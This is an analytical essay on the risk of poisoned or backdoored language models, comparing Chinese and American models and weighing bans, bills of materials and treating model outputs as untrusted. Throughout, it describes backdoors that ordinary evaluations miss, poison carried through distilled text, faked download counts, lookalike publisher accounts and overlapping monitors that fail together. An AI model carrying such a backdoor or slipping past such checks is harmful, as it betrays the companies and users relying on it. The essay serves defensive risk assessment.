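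Distrust can also reduce harm by making people more careful about permissions, while trust can increase it by making them less careful. Suppose a company thinks an American closed model is ten times less likely to be poisoned than a Chinese open-weight one, so it connects the American model to its main systems and keeps the Chinese model in an isolated test area. A backdoor would do 50 times as much damage in the main systems as in the test area. Even if the company is right about the odds, and everything else is equal, its expected harm from the American model is five times as high.

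People who avoid models from certain countries can also use products built on them without knowing it. The foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report with the Select Committee on China warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. For example, Cursor released Composer 2 without telling customers which model it was built on.

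These products differ in how much of the original model they retain. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes an experiment in which CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised models, trained a model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence that they existed, while a model distilled from it answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

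This differs from CrowdStrike's finding that a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers kept R1's biases, often in a stronger form. The teachers, students and questions all differed, so distillation may preserve a bias in one case and lose it in another. CTGT has a commercial interest in showing that customised models can be free of their teachers' faults, although it says the models it sells don't use Chinese models. Its experiment tested for open censorship, which anyone can check for with a direct question, and doesn't show whether a hidden trigger would survive distillation.

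### Can an attacker fake the signs of a good model?

Buyers who can't test for a backdoor may rely on how many people have downloaded a model, where it ranks, or whose name is on it. There is little good evidence on how much each factor influences their choice, and OpenRouter's usage data can't isolate the effect of a familiar name.

None of these signs measures safety directly. An automated system may download the same file every time it starts, so download counts can exceed the number of users, and someone who downloads a model hasn't necessarily inspected it. Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an opinion piece from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, treats 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models as proof that they are the most widely adopted open-source system in the world. The repository with the password-stealing script reached the top of Hugging Face's trending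 list.

Rankings have a similar weakness. The newsletter article *The Daily Driver* (chinaaidispatch, 2026) reports that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 came second on Code Arena, where users compare two models' code without knowing which model wrote it. It also warns that a benchmark score is "close to the weakest signal a model can show you". This warning applies even more to safety, since the poisoned datasets that Wu and colleagues built raised benchmark scores.

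Download counts are probably the easiest sign to fake. If a counter records requests for a file, one program can add as many downloads as a thousand people, though a repository can try to filter out repeats. Faking 700 million downloads would attract attention, but a stranger's adapter needs only a few thousand to look established.

If attackers fake a sign often enough, it becomes a warning. For a sign $S$, such as a high download count,

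$$\text{odds of poison after seeing } S = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(S \mid \text{poisoned})}{P(S \mid \text{clean})}.$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose one derivative in 1,000 is poisoned, and 5% of clean derivatives reach 10,000 downloads. If attackers buy enough downloads to get half of the poisoned derivatives to that number, poisoned derivatives are 10 times as likely as clean ones to reach it. A derivative with 10,000 downloads then has about a 1% chance of being poisoned, instead of 0.1%. A popular copy from an unknown publisher therefore isn't necessarily a safer choice. A sign of safety, such as a high download count, helps the buyer only if honest publishers can produce it more easily than attackers can.

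A well-known name is better evidence because it takes years to earn, so attackers try to use someone else's. Mithril Security did this with its lookalike "EleuterAI" account. Promotion can also make an unfamiliar name famous. PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* summarises a 2025 congressional report that cites the research firm Graphika, which found that social media accounts affiliated with China had "amplified and celebrated" DeepSeek's model when it came out.

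That is evidence of promotion, not of faked downloads or a faked ranking. The summary gives no estimate of how many people tried DeepSeek because of these accounts. Many would have tried it anyway, since it was capable and cheap.

### The House committees' finding

The fifth finding of the House committees' report is that security risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

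Uren (2026), writing for the national security site Lawfare, calls the report "a bit handwavy" on this point. He takes the finding to mean that some risks may be hard to detect, which he supposes is true of any AI system. He thinks companies should account for such risks no matter where a model was made.

The committees are right that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor, since poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones in several experiments. But researchers planted those backdoors in both American and Chinese models, so the experiments also support Uren's reply. To show that Chinese models are more dangerous in this respect, the committees would need evidence that Chinese developers are more likely to plant backdoors. The National Intelligence Law gives Beijing a way to demand a backdoor, but it isn't evidence that Beijing has demanded one.

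The public evidence is weaker than some of the committees' claims. Near the start of the investigation, Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* quoted John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, as saying that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". Seven months later, according to Yeni Şafak, the report did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information. Semafor writes that no solid evidence has ever supported fears of hidden backdoors in these models.

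The committees also received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex. Outsiders can't tell whether it contains anything better.

The most alarming examples in the foreword are about people using models to attack others, and have little to do with poisoning. The committees cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and they warn that anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions by an attacker who used a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model. Persuading DoorDash to stop using Kimi wouldn't protect a bank from an attacker who has downloaded Zhipu's model.

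The foreword also compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees acknowledge that a model's derivatives are harder to trace than hardware. But a downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a telephone network may depend on its manufacturer for updates. DoorDash also told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once.

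### Warnings from companies that sell closed models

Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's international business, said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", Cybernews reports. According to an article quoted by the forum user nkat2112, executives at leading Western AI companies increasingly warn about Chinese open-weight models but tend not to mention that these models threaten their own business. The threat to their business is real, since Revolut's engineers had been using products from Anthropic and OpenAI.

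Princen's claim is partly true, because strangers can publish poisoned copies only of models they can download. But a customer who never uses a stranger's copy avoids that risk, and may then be better able to check the model than a customer of Anthropic. Princen's phrase "by definition" wrongly implies that every use of an open-weight model carries the same risk.

Supporters of open weights also have commercial interests. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), technology companies argue that open weights let customers evaluate models, adapt them and control their own data. Microsoft sells the cloud computing that many customers would use to run these models. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips used to run such models, also dismissed concerns about Chinese models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS adds that the companies' letter doesn't mention China.

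Openness does help inspection. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, told an audience in Lisbon that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in open models, so people can fix them. But openness helps less with models than with open-source software. A programmer can read a line of code and see that it skips a password check, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading billions of weights, and even scanners often fail.

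Open weights let outsiders examine a model, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1. But this doesn't help a hospital that downloads an obscure derivative unless somebody has tested that derivative, and experts mostly examine famous models.

### Bans

The Department of Homeland Security signed an order in July 2026, made public in October, that requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to the Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order also exempts national security systems, which come under separate rules.

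DHS's reasons mostly concern data. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, DHS objected that user data is stored in China and that prompts and answers are sent to servers there. DHS also said that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that DHS based this claim on research that found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those flaws are a good reason not to install the app, but they aren't evidence about the models' weights.

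The order would still protect agencies from a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights, because it also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. This lowers $N$ in the formula for such an attack. The order does not protect agencies from a poisoned copy of Qwen or Llama, or from a poisoned closed model. It also depends on an agency knowing which of its suppliers use DeepSeek, which a supplier may not have disclosed.

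ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that DHS wants agencies to monitor network traffic, keep better logs and add controls against data theft until the removal is complete. These measures would help against a data-stealing backdoor in any model, so agencies have good reason to keep them after DeepSeek is gone.

The House committees want a wider ban. Yeni Şafak reports that they would bar Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending grant money on them. Congress hasn't enacted any of this.

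A ban reduces harm only if the replacement is safer. If $N$ users move from a model with a chance $p_1$ of being poisoned to one with a chance $p_2$, and nothing else changes, the expected harm falls by

$$N\,(p_1 - p_2)\,q\,D.$$

This is negative if $p_2$ is larger. Suppose a contractor replaced the original Qwen, run by a large cloud company, with a Llama derivative from an unknown publisher. The contractor would have obeyed the ban but probably increased the risk.

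A ban would also be difficult to enforce. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A government can check what its own agencies buy much more easily than what a subcontractor downloaded last year. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Semafor that CTGT's results call into question whether a ban makes sense, since the models are "raw materials".

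CNAS wants the government to build up evidence first, and argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring the risks. That seems sensible for poisoning, where the estimates of $p$ are mostly guesses. But CNAS also recommends direct action to weaken China's AI developers, so its advice isn't neutral.

### Safer alternatives

Another approach is to give people something better to switch to. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, told Rogin and Frankel that the United States has to lead in open-source models (*Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*). The best recommendation in the House report, according to Uren, is a national programme that would offer American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and government customers.

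The programme would also give developers lawful access to America's leading closed models for training. This might produce good cheap models quickly, but text from the closed models could carry a hidden preference, as a teacher model's text did in the Phantom Transfer experiments. Developers would need to trust the closed models, and the owners of those models would need to keep attackers out of the process that generates the text.

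The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting large AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations. Buyers would have more choice among known developers, but the evaluators might still miss a backdoor, especially if they had no access to the training data.

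*Andrew Lohn’s Testimony Before House of Representatives Science, Space and Technology Subcommittees* addresses the problem of unknown copies more directly. It recommended that public bodies such as NIST help provide trusted versions of shared AI resources, and that Congress pay for audits, which few people volunteer to do. If a public body provided trusted versions of popular compressed copies, hobbyists would no longer have to rely on strangers for them, but a mistake by that body would affect everyone who trusted it.

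### An AI bill of materials

A bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. The House committees propose one for AI, so that companies and agencies can find out which models their systems contain. Lohn recommended something similar for software the government buys or builds.

Such a list mainly helps after someone discovers a poisoned model, because affected companies can find and remove it sooner. It does nothing to prevent poisoning. Suppose a backdoor in a base model costs a travel agency $5,000 a day. If the agency takes 60 days to learn that its booking assistant contains that model, it loses $300,000. With an accurate list, it might find out in one day and lose $5,000.

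Besides the finished model's name, the list would need to include the base model, any adapters, the exact version of each file, and preferably the models that generated training data, since poison can spread through the text they produce. A supplier may not know all of this, or could deliberately leave an item out. If the company has fine-tuned the base model, comparing hashes won't reveal the omission.

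### Treating the model as untrusted

DoorDash told the committees that it treats its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Uren, who quotes the company's answer, finds this reassuring. Of all these measures, this one depends least on knowing who made the model or how somebody might have poisoned it.

For example, when a customer-service model proposes a refund, a separate program can refuse it unless the order exists and the refund is no larger than the order's price. A backdoor might still make the model propose a false refund, but the check limits $D$ to the price of one order. The program applies the same rule whether the proposal results from a backdoor, a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake.

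DoorDash also checks model files against cryptographic hashes and allows only secure file formats. These measures guard against replaced files and ordinary malware, but not against a backdoor already in the weights when the developer published them.

The company also relies on several overlapping safeguards. If three independent checks each miss 20% of malicious actions, all three together miss

$$0.2^3 = 0.8\%.$$

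If they all look for the same suspicious words, an action that gets past one will probably get past the others, and the combined figure could be close to 20%. DoorDash's description doesn't show which is closer to the truth, and it comes from a company answering a congressional inquiry.

Some harmful outputs are also hard to check. A program can compare a refund with a price, but it can't easily detect that a summary of a customer's complaint left out the important part, or that code contains a subtle flaw. A person or another model has to check those outputs, and people tend to check less carefully when the model they are checking is usually right.

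Checking a cheap model also uses up some of the money it saves. At Nagle and Yue's average prices for 2025, an open-weight model saved $1.63 per million input tokens, so one hour of a reviewer's time at $60 would cancel the saving on about 37 million tokens. But a careful company would also pay for that hour if it used a closed model, since it can't inspect the weights. If it skips the review because it trusts the developer, it is paying part of the closed model's higher price for confidence that nobody has tested.
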